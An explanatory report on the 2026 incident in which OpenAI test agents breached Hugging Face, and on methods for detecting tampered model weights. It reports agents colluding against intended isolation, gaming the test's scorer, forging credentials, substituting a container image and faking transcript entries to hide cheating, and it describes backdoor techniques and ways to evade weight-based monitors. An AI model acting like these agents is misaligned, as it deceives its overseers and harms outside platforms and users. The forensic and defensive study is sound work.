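The agents had full control of the sandbox, so they could have deleted or invented entries in its logs. An entry is much harder to fake if Hugging Face's own logs show the same action at the same time. Comparing the two sets of logs can also help estimate how many actions both missed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agents' log contains 800 actions inside Hugging Face, the platform's logs contain 600, and 540 of these appear in both. The agents' log then contains 90% of the actions in the platform's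 logs. If it also contains 90% of all actions, the total is 800 / 0.9, or about 889. Together, the logs contain 860 different actions, so about 29 are missing from both. This estimate is too low if the same actions tend to be missing from both logs, which is likely when an intruder is trying to hide them.

Logs of commands are weaker evidence of who acted and why than of what was done. Hugging Face's timeline describes a single agent that wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, later had access to about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, which included the agents' written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them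 apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face had correctly inferred the link to the test, but it could not have learned this motive from its logs.

### Decoding the hidden traffic

The agents sent commands and stolen data through public services, including datasets on Hugging Face itself. Before sending the data, they compressed it, cut it into pieces and scrambled it with a key. A plain search for stolen secrets relies on recognisable text, such as the fixed letters that begin many access tokens. Compression and scrambling remove those patterns, so the search finds nothing even though the log contains all the data.

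According to noze, a plain search found only 25% of the secrets. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that investigators found the rest after reproducing the key, which was in the agents' own logs. Without the sandbox logs, they might have had the stolen data but been unable to read it.

The 25% is a share of the secrets that investigators eventually found. If the intruder took other secrets by a route that the recovered logs don't cover, the plain search missed those too, and its true detection rate was below 25%.

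If a company replaces only the credentials it knows are stolen, any stolen secret it missed will keep working. Hugging Face therefore also began replacing secrets without waiting for evidence that the agents had taken them. OpenAI also had a problem with a leftover secret, on 19 July. Its August 2026 technical report describes how agents running on a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in readable storage, and used it to forge new administrator credentials for an internal server. Like Storm-0558, they could get in without leaving any program behind.

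Reading 17,600 actions by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face turned to AI models. It first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze and the security newsletter tl;dr sec identify the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

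Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face said AI let it do in hours what would usually take days. It advises other companies to have a model they can run themselves tested and ready before an incident.

AI analysis can be wrong, though. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on what they call "often-unreliable AI agents" to get through more than a thousand very long transcripts. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. In one case, an OpenAI agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive.

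Errors like this matter most for negative findings. An investigator can check a flagged command in the log, but if the model flags nothing, the only full check is to reread everything. Investigators can estimate the model's d by hiding known malicious commands in the logs and counting how many it finds, though the estimate may be too high, as with planted backdoors.

### How OpenAI found that the agents were its own

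On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own research systems, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents had been storing files in a user's account at an outside company. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to replace them.

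Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation. The programmer Simon Willison reconstructed this exchange from a conference talk by OpenAI (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

The matching credentials were not conclusive, because the agents had found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them. OpenAI says only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident. The outside account was also weak evidence on its own, since its credentials had leaked publicly. The server name was probably the best clue because few outsiders would have a reason to use it, though an intruder could have planted it to mislead.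 All three were very unlikely to match by chance, and OpenAI then had the agents' messages and transcripts to confirm the link.

Investigators rarely get such help. Here, the rest of the evidence belonged to a company that had asked for help with some stolen passwords, while in the Microsoft case it belonged to a foreign espionage group.

### The earlier alerts

Several of Hugging Face's monitoring systems raised alerts during the attack. According to noze, nobody gave them a high enough priority or connected them at the time. Hugging Face said in its first disclosure that it discovered the compromise by correlating such signals, so it presumably connected them late. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

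OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network for open connections. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that the agents were leaving each other messages and reaching other machines through the package server that supplied their software. The staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

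The server stopped working on 4 July because the agents were using it so heavily, and this caused another alert on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised user and other changes showing that the agents had taken administrator control. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The next day the agents set up a new message board, and they broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

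OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time, and accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. On 27 June the responders correctly identified the source of the scan, but agents are expected to hack in a hacking test, so the activity looked more acceptable than it was. Repairing the server on 5 July did not change the agents' tasks or their habit of looking for ways around obstacles. The alerts worked and somebody read them, but detection failed at the last step, recognising what the records meant.

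In July, Reuters cited sources who said that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for a week. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's later account gives a similar interval, saying that the attack ended on 13 July and that the company linked it to its agents on 20 July.

### What each negative finding rests on

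"Verified unchanged" means that someone compared a file or system with a trusted reference and found that they matched. This check has a d close to 1 for any change made after the reference was created, provided the intruder could not alter the reference too. "No evidence of change" means that someone looked for signs of a change and found none. The d of that search depends on which records survive and how well the investigators read them.

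On 16 July, Hugging Face distinguished between finding no evidence of tampering and confirming that there was none. It had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on its site), while its published packages and container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run) were "verified clean". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* was less careful and reported the first finding as a statement that nobody had tampered with any public models, datasets or Spaces.

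The first four findings in the table come from Hugging Face's timeline as noze summarises it, and the last comes from OpenAI's report.

| Finding | Evidence | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Container images and packages are unchanged | Hashes match the expected values | A change made before someone recorded the expected hash |
| No unauthorised change to source code | Review of commits (saved changes), branches (parallel versions) and automated workflows | Deleted branches, changes that look legitimate |
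| Agents read an internal database but never wrote to it | Hugging Face's review; its basis matters, as explained below | Writes that the database did not log |
| No bulk copying | Records of network traffic | Small transfers, ordinary-looking downloads |
| No workload ran the image substituted in OpenAI's cache | No sign that one fetched or ran it | Runs whose records are missing or false |

The first finding is the strongest, but it depends partly on the second. The agents had permission to write to some of Hugging Face's source code. If they had changed that code before the company built an image from it, the image would have contained their change and its hash would still have matched.

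The review found no unauthorised commits or branches, but OpenAI reports that on 13 July the agents modified a private Hugging Face repository, opened a draft proposal to change the code and triggered the automated process that tests such proposals. Someone then closed the proposal and deleted the branch. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the reviewers meant only what remained afterwards. Since noze mentions the proposal elsewhere in its article, its summary of the review may be too brief. Intelliway adds that a security policy blocked the agents' script, whereas OpenAI writes as though it ran. The accounts agree that no malicious change reached the released software.

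The database finding would be very strong if the stolen credentials allowed only reading, because the agents then could not have written anything. If the credentials also allowed writing, the finding depends on a complete log of changes. Intelliway reports that the agents tried to connect to another database and failed because it accepted only approved connections. A block like this is better evidence than a log search because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing an entry.

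Traffic records are good evidence that no very large transfer took place, but the agents still copied a good deal. OpenAI reports that they downloaded four private code repositories and a 16 MB private archive, which they encrypted and uploaded to a public dataset in five parts. They also used a forged token to download a 731 MB file from a user's account. A download of that size would hardly stand out on a platform built for sharing large files. Hugging Face says that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. The repositories held Hugging Face's own code, so they were not customer content. The two companies' accounts are therefore compatible if the archive and the 731 MB file, both CyberGym material, belonged to those five datasets.

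Hugging Face saw no evidence of tampering with public models, which is the most important finding for people who download them. The 14 leaked credentials belonged to accounts with permission to write to the platform. If an agent had used one to replace a model in that account, Hugging Face's logs would have recorded an authorised upload by the account's owner, much as Storm-0558's logins appeared under its victims' names. Only the owner could recognise such a change, so Hugging Face's advice that users replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts was sensible.

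### The substituted image at OpenAI

From 9 July the agents also attacked OpenAI's own package server. They got it to store one of their container images under the name of a trusted CyberGym image, so any workload requesting the trusted image could have received the substitute. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload had fetched or run the substitute.

According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the METR and Redwood review, the agents stored modified versions of the programs they had to attack and then tried to crash the originals, hoping that a restart would load the modified versions. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to try this. An investigator should therefore not start by assuming that the image is very unlikely to have run.

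Suppose the starting probability that a run occurred is 20%. If OpenAI's search had an 80% chance of revealing a run, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 4.8%. If the search had only a 40% chance, the probability falls to about 13%. OpenAI's report describes what the search found but doesn't estimate how likely it was to find a run.

The agents gained administrator access to the package server on 13 July, so its download log is not fully trustworthy from then on. The machines that run the workloads would provide better evidence if each recorded the hash of every image it started and sent the record somewhere the agents could not reach. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the whole cluster. Wiping and rebuilding machines is a good way to remove an intruder, but it also destroys any evidence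 that nobody has copied first.

### Records the agents tried to falsify

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained an answer, so many of them looked for ways to hide evidence of cheating. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, where an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The examples they saw were small tests and easy to notice. Greenblatt describes one in which a command that should have made the program wait returned immediately.

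The agents also altered some action logs, but not the logs OpenAI used to produce the transcripts. The reviewers saw no successful edit to the original record between 7 and 13 July.

OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the 7% unless those graders and monitors use a different log, or OpenAI means only that nobody edited the stored record afterwards. An append-only log would not prevent false entries, because they are already false when the system records them. The 7% also includes only the false entries that the reviewers recognised, so it leaves out any that were made well enough to pass as normal.

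The review's limits affect how far readers can rely on its negative findings. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their report notes. The scope excluded the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so the review cannot confirm that the substituted image never ran. OpenAI says it brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings.

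Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account, so that account is not fully independent of OpenAI either. OpenAI's contribution probably made the timeline more complete, and OpenAI had little reason to play down damage to public models if Hugging Face could contradict it using its own logs. But an outside investigator would need to see the logs to know how far each negative finding can be trusted.

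### What the legal proceedings have added

The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that the attorneys general of fifteen US states soon demanded that OpenAI preserve every record of the breach, including any notes the agents had left for future versions of themselves. The Microsoft case shows why such a demand should come early, before routine deletion removes the logs. Alabama followed with a subpoena, which its attorney general announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

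California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it tested its agents without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state says in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators about more than 80. These are not 80 successful attacks, but if the figures are right, OpenAI had publicly reported only about a third of the incidents it had recognised.

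The complaint also describes an agent that left its test environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If so, OpenAI had become much quicker at noticing such behaviour but was still slow to act on it.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). The company described its efforts to understand the agents' behaviour as extensive and transparent. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

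The reported claims concern OpenAI's safeguards and public statements, not Hugging Face's findings about its models, code or images. The case could still produce better evidence on the substituted image. If it reaches legal discovery, California could request the download and workload logs behind OpenAI's finding and have its own experts examine them.

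## Signed manifests and trusted copies: finding changes in stored weights

Hugging Face could call its container images "verified clean" because it had expected hashes to compare them with. A developer that wants the same assurance about its own weights has to record a reference state before an intruder arrives and keep that record out of the intruder's reach.

### Fixing the reference state

Developers usually store a large checkpoint as a set of files called shards. To record a reference state, signing software hashes every shard and writes a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list pairing each file's path with its hash. The developer then signs the manifest, so one signature covers every file on the list. Before a server loads the model, a verifier checks the signature, hashes each file again and compares the results with the manifest.

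The main standard for signed model manifests is OpenSSF Model Signing. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented it in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. OpenSSF is an industry foundation for the security of open-source software. Contributors to the standard include Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Intel and Red Hat. A manifest can cover the weights, the configuration files, the datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model.

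The standard lets developers sign with a long-lived key, a company certificate or "keyless" signing through Sigstore, an open-source signing project. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that in keyless signing, the training system proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log. An insider who releases a model under the company's name leaves an entry in that log, but this helps only if someone at the company monitors it.

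*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to sign and verify models of a terabyte or more at every stage of their lifecycle. It proposes hashing on graphics processors and arranging the hashes in a tree, so that a small change doesn't require rehashing the whole model. However, Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards adds up to 53%. Delay is therefore a poor reason to skip the check on loading, but the developer still has to hash and sign the model again after every round of fine-tuning or compression.

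### A test on a backdoored model

Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe tested such a verifier in the experiment that changed about 0.02% of a model's parameters. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly downloadable model with about 176 billion weights. Besides its main network, the model has a large lookup table of learned values for short sequences of text. The researchers left both unchanged and retrained only the six tensors (arrays of weights) that control how the looked-up values enter the computation, 32.8 million weights in all.

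Researchers trained two backdoored versions of a model, one for each of two collections of harmful requests. With the trigger in the prompt, the models complied with 47.8% of the requests from one collection and 64.0% from the other. Without the trigger, they complied with 0.9% and 0%. On 100 ordinary factual questions, one backdoored version answered 84% correctly and the clean model 87%, a gap too small to raise suspicion.

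The verifier uses a signed manifest that ties an approved version of the model to the hash of every shard. It refuses to load a model if a file is missing, added or modified. It accepted the untouched checkpoint and rejected the altered one, flagging exactly the six altered tensors. A shard's hash can show only that something in the shard changed, so identifying the tensors requires a finer comparison. Fogel and colleagues also compared the clean and attacked files themselves by hashing every tensor, and found that the same six tensors differed and all the metadata matched.

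The test mainly showed that the software worked on a full-size model. It used one clean and one altered checkpoint, which would be weak evidence for most detectors but hardly matters for this one, because d follows from the hash function.

The high d depends on hashing everything. A verifier that hashed only the lookup table would have passed the backdoored model, because the attackers had not changed the table. Checking a random sample is also risky. If six of a checkpoint's 1,000 tensors are altered and the verifier hashes 100 chosen at random, it has about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of missing all six, so d is only about 47%.

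### Who signs models, and who checks

By 2026 some publishers sign their models, but few users appear to check the signatures automatically. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Red Hat ships a verifier that checks models before a server starts. But Kliukovkin reports that enforcement is still manual when servers download their models. He has proposed building enforcement into KServe, a widely used system for running models, and the proposal was still under review in July 2026. The standard's reference software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), is labelled "alpha".

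*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that it is common to sign the weights or the packaged program but not the templates and settings around them, which people treat as ordinary editable code. The attack it describes uses those unsigned files. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but open model hubs rarely do this.

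Many users also run a different file from the one the developer signed. People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantized copy, which stores each weight less precisely, for instance in about 4 bits instead of 16. A third party often makes this copy. Its hash differs from the original's, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The third party can sign the copy, but that proves only who made it. To verify that the copy was made faithfully from the original, someone has to repeat the quantization and get the same hash.

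*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in the most common format for such copies. Of these, 198 contained a usable model, but none recorded everything needed for an exact rebuild. This is partly because the format has no field for the compiler and processor settings, which affect rounding and therefore the final bytes.

Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files in four repositories from the published information alone. Once they worked out the missing settings, they rebuilt seven of eight files bit for bit. They also tried a statistical test for cases where an exact rebuild fails. The test could miss random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, because the changes were indistinguishable from harmless rounding differences, and it failed to detect a targeted edit. They therefore recommend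 relying on exact rebuilds.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signed manifest has a d close to 1 for changes made between signing and checking, but a d of zero for changes made before signing. This is true whether the intruder poisoned the training data, edited a checkpoint or took over the build system, the software that assembles a release. Fogel and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their verifier.

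Suppose investigators put the probability of tampering at 5% and think an intruder was equally likely to have acted before or after signing. A perfect hash check detects only changes made after signing, so its overall detection probability d is 0.5, and a match lowers the probability of tampering only to about 2.6%. A stronger hash function would not improve this figure, but signing earlier would, for example by having the training job sign each checkpoint as it saves it.

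An intruder who steals the signing key can alter the weights, write a new manifest and sign it. The verifier would accept the altered weights, much as Microsoft's mail system accepted Storm-0558's forged tokens. A developer can still detect the replacement if an outside party holds the hash of the original manifest, or if the log of signatures contains an entry that nobody at the company made.

An intruder may not need the signing key, because a signature check on its own accepts anything the developer ever signed, including an old version with a known flaw. Kliukovkin therefore proposes letting operators also "pin" a model by recording the exact hash they expect. The server then rejects every other version, whoever signed it.

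An intruder can also change the files after they are checked. In the system that Kliukovkin studied, the check runs once, after the download, and the files stay on a disk that other programs in the same group can sometimes access. If the model server crashes and restarts, it may load those files again without a new check. Changes made in the server's memory don't alter the files, so even constant rechecking would miss them.

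### Programs, prompts and settings

To run a model, a program combines the model's weights with the input. Some file formats store that program with the weights as a computational graph, which lists the operations and their order. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) showed that an attacker can put a backdoor in the graph without retraining the model or changing its learned weights.

They took 100 harmless prompts and 100 that their target models refused. They ran both sets through each model and averaged its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, for each set. The difference between the two averages gave a direction associated with refusal. They then added operations to the graph that check for a trigger phrase and, if it is present, shift the activations along this direction so that the model stops refusing. They disguised the trigger check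 as ordinary matrix arithmetic.

The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0% to 62% on Microsoft's Phi-3 and from 0% to 70% on Meta's Llama 3.2. Replies took about 1.2% longer, roughly 5 milliseconds, which few operators would notice. A checksum of the weights alone would still match. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the whole graph, so that adding or reordering operations invalidates the signature. A manifest that covers every file in a release already does this if the program is one of those files.

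The system prompt is also outside the weights. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. After Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that the change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit got around the company's review process. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February.

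The public noticed because Grok's behaviour was so odd. A subtler instruction, such as one to recommend a particular company slightly more often, could have lasted much longer. In response, xAI published Grok's prompts on GitHub, added checks on edits and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Outsiders now have a reference copy, but they cannot confirm that xAI's servers use it. xAI can confirm this if each server hashes the prompt it loads and sends the hash to a log that the people who edit prompts cannot change.

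### Subtracting the trusted weights

A mismatch between a file and its reference may have a harmless cause, such as a damaged download, a newer version or compression on a different machine. Investigators should keep the suspect file even after restoring a clean one, because comparing the two may reveal what the intruder wanted. If both copies have the same architecture, investigators can compare them by subtracting the trusted weights from the suspect ones.

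The difference may have a simple structure. One compact way to edit a layer is to add the product of a column of numbers, u, and a row of numbers, vᵀ, so that W′ = W + uvᵀ. Take u = (1, 2, −1) and v = (3, 0, 1):

```
       2  0  1             5  0  2                 3  0  1
W  =   1  3  0      W′ =   7  3  2      W′ − W =   6  0  2
       0  1  2            −3  1  1                −3  0 −1
```

The edit is hard to see in W′, but in the difference every row is a multiple of (3, 0, 1). A matrix like this, whose rows are all multiples of a single row, has rank one.

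This form also shows how a backdoor can stay hidden. A layer multiplies its input x by its weights, so the edited layer computes W′x = Wx + u(v·x). The number v·x measures how strongly the input matches v, so in effect v detects the trigger and u is the response. For x = (0, 5, 0), v·x is zero, and the original and edited layers both give (0, 15, 5). For x = (1, 0, 0), v·x is 3, so the edited layer adds three times u and gives (5, 7, −3) instead of (2, 1, 0).

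Ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves a broader difference. In its simplest form, each training step adds one small product like uvᵀ for every token, or piece of text, in the batch. These products vary across thousands of different examples, so the rows of their sum are not all multiples of a single row. For instance, a difference with the rows (0.1, −0.2, 0), (0, 0.1, 0.3) and (−0.1, 0, 0.2) has rank three, the highest possible for a matrix of this size.

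Rank alone doesn't distinguish an attack from legitimate changes. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which saves memory by restricting the change to a low rank. An attacker who trains in a backdoor can also produce a broad difference. The BadEngram attackers trained millions of weights, so there is no reason to expect their change to have rank one. The structure of the difference is more useful for deciding where to look next than for identifying an attack.

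### Reading behaviour from the weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use this structure in *Watch the Weights*. For each of two weight matrices per layer, they take the difference and apply singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits any matrix into rank-one pieces and orders them by size. They keep the 20 largest pieces from each, which gives 40 directions per layer. They then run ordinary conversations through the suspect model and record how closely its activations align with each direction. If a new input produces an alignment outside the range seen so far, the monitor flags the input and widens the range.

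False alarms become rarer with use. If all the inputs so far are ordinary, the nth one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the limit is about 0.26% after a million inputs.

They tested the monitor on models that they or other researchers had backdoored to drop their safety rules when a trigger appeared. The table shows how often the monitor flagged inputs containing a trigger by the time the model finished its reply.

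| How the backdoor got in | Triggered inputs flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% for each | 0.20% to 0.42% |
| LoRA, several triggers at once | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, two kinds of trigger | 100% for each | 0.56% to 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, several triggers at once | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |

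Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 66.7%. They attribute that lower figure to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations, and report a much better result with other words. The explanation is plausible, but it also suggests an attacker can weaken the monitor by choosing a common trigger. The monitor still did far better than BEAT, a method that only queries the model. On the five models with poisoned feedback, BEAT caught 0.3% to 32% of triggered inputs at a false-alarm rate of 2%, while the weight-based monitor caught at least 98.7%.

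The monitor did less well on some models trained to forget a subject. It flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of harmful requests in another, but only 36% of questions about dangerous biology and hacking in a third.

These percentages measure how often the monitor notices someone using a backdoor. An investigator who has just found a mismatch wants to know whether a backdoor exists, and the monitor cannot show that until a trigger appears in the conversations, as Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge. If an intruder plants a trigger and waits a year to use it, d is zero for a search of that year's traffic. If nobody examines an early use of the trigger, the monitor widens its range to include that use and may miss the next one.

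The same method can also reveal changes that are less secret. Researchers ran a million conversations through three public models and had an AI model summarise the ones that aligned most with each direction. The summaries pointed to frequent emoji use in Alibaba's Qwen, and a follow-up test confirmed it: Qwen used emoji in 50% of suitable replies, against 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But for OLMo, whose training data is public, they found no direction about politics, although politics made up 2% to 4% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled. They suspect that this data had not changed the model's behaviour much.

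All this requires the original model. When applied to the suspect weights alone, the method worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

### Reading behaviour from the activation difference

Investigators can also give both models the same text and subtract one model's activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this with 33 narrowly fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes. Six gave bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

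Researchers fed each fine-tuned model and its original version 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in their activations over the first five tokens, halfway through the network. They translated this average into words with a technique called Patchscope, and between 20% and 80% of the top words related to the fine-tuning. When they amplified the average and added it back into the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its training data. One model fine-tuned on baking, for example, answered a request for a joke with something like a recipe.

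To test how useful these clues were, the researchers gave them to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent could also ask the two models five questions. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models, all but three. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions. Details were harder to identify. The agent with the clues scored at least four out of five for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent did so for 1%.

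The trusted copy didn't have to be recent. In a test with five false facts on two kinds of model, the agent did about as well when it compared the suspect model with a much earlier version, from before the developer had trained it to chat. An old backup may therefore still help an investigator who has no newer safe copy.

But an intruder can probably avoid leaving such a clear trace. Minder and colleagues think it arises because every training example shares a theme, so the model learns to represent that theme all the time. When they mixed in one sample of ordinary web text for every ten training examples, the trace became much weaker. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged more than two points out of five. The mixing made one model learn the false facts less well, but affected the other two much less. Broad training, the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot, left little or no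 trace. The 91% therefore applies to narrow fine-tuning by people who were not trying to hide it.

Comparing activations can miss a backdoor, because random web text is unlikely to contain a rare trigger. In the small matrix example, the input (0, 5, 0) gave the same output from both layers, so comparing activations on such inputs would not reveal the edit. Subtracting one set of weights from the other would reveal it immediately, so investigators with a trusted copy should compare the weights as well.

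### Finding out which model a checkpoint came from

Before subtracting one set of weights from another, investigators need to know which trusted copy to use, and labels can be mistaken or falsified. An intruder may have swapped in a different model, or a thief may have disguised a stolen one by reordering its neurons. Reordering moves nearly every weight without changing the model's answers, so plain subtraction would show large differences between the disguised model and the original.

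*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) introduces a test that such rearrangement does not affect. Many blocks in a language model multiply their input by one matrix, W_in, apply a simple function, and multiply the result by a second matrix, W_out. Reordering the neurons in between with a permutation matrix P changes these matrices to PW_in and W_outPᵀ. Their product, W_outPᵀPW_in, still equals W_outW_in because PᵀP is the identity matrix. The test compares these products between two models, block by block, after removing a component that training gives to all networks of this kind and that would otherwise make unrelated models look slightly alike. A score near 1 means shared ancestry, and a score near 0 means none.

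In a case study on Meta's Llama 2, two known descendants scored 0.995 and 0.996. A third, Code Llama, scored 0.336 after extensive further training. Seven independently trained models with the same or nearly the same design all scored below 0.001. Small models trained from scratch to copy another model's answers scored about 0.002, so the test also distinguishes descent from imitation.

Thakur and Khoury set the threshold at the highest score among known unrelated models. With seven of these, the method guarantees only that an unrelated model has at most a 1 in 8 chance of scoring above the threshold, although the wide gap in the Llama scores suggests that the real risk is much lower. A thief can also try to evade the test. On small networks, an attack that lowered the score to the threshold reduced performance by 1.5%, and pushing the score reliably below the threshold reduced performance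 by 12%.

The score is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which of two models came first, and it works only on models with the same number and width of layers. Investigators can use it to detect a swap for an unrelated model and to choose which trusted copy to subtract. But it is almost useless for detecting a small edit, because a checkpoint with ten altered neurons is still a close descendant of the original and would score near 1.

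## Weights altered in memory while the stored file stays intact

Hashes and weight comparisons check stored files, but a running model uses a copy of the weights in memory, mostly on the server's graphics processors (GPUs). The server may not read the file again for weeks. Anthropic notes in a paper on confidential inference that the computation needs direct access to the weight values, so encrypting the stored file doesn't protect the copy in use. An intruder who can write to that memory can change the model's answers without altering any file the developer signed.

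### The attack through a server's management hardware

Eclypsium, the security firm behind the chest-pain example, demonstrated this attack in October 2026 on an NVIDIA computing platform. In another test, its researchers changed a model's weights remotely and greatly raised the probability it assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. According to Scripps News, the attack takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing.

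The attacker needs a network connection to one of two small computers inside the server: the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators manage the machine remotely, or the data processing unit (DPU), which takes over networking and similar work from the main processor. Certain security settings also have to be off. An attacker who controls the DPU can read and change code and data in the server's memory without going through the main processor. BMCs are a realistic way in, since the researcher HD Moore disclosed several flaws in them that summer.

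In the conference talk *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael describe related work at Eclypsium. They bypassed the check meant to let only approved software start on NVIDIA's BlueField 3 DPU and installed a bootkit, malware that loads before the operating system. They then used the DPU to attack the memory of the server it was supposed to protect.

NVIDIA replied that it had found nothing in the "hypothetical scenarios" that was new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two outside experts who reviewed the findings for CNN, agreed that the method is fundamentally the same as other direct memory attacks, so he saw no reason to doubt the results. The attack can still work where the protections are off. Eclypsium said the protections' effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them, but neither company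 estimated in its statement how many operators get this wrong.

Eclypsium sells security monitoring for AI hardware, so it benefits if the demonstration alarms people. However, Garland's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), which is Eclypsium's own account, describes the demonstration as joint work with NVIDIA, which had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own platform.

Eclypsium's examples are easy to recognise as wrong. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes a possibility from the firm's report that would be harder to notice, in which altered weights make a coding model more likely to weaken a security check or choose an unsafe software component. Geller also notes that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers.

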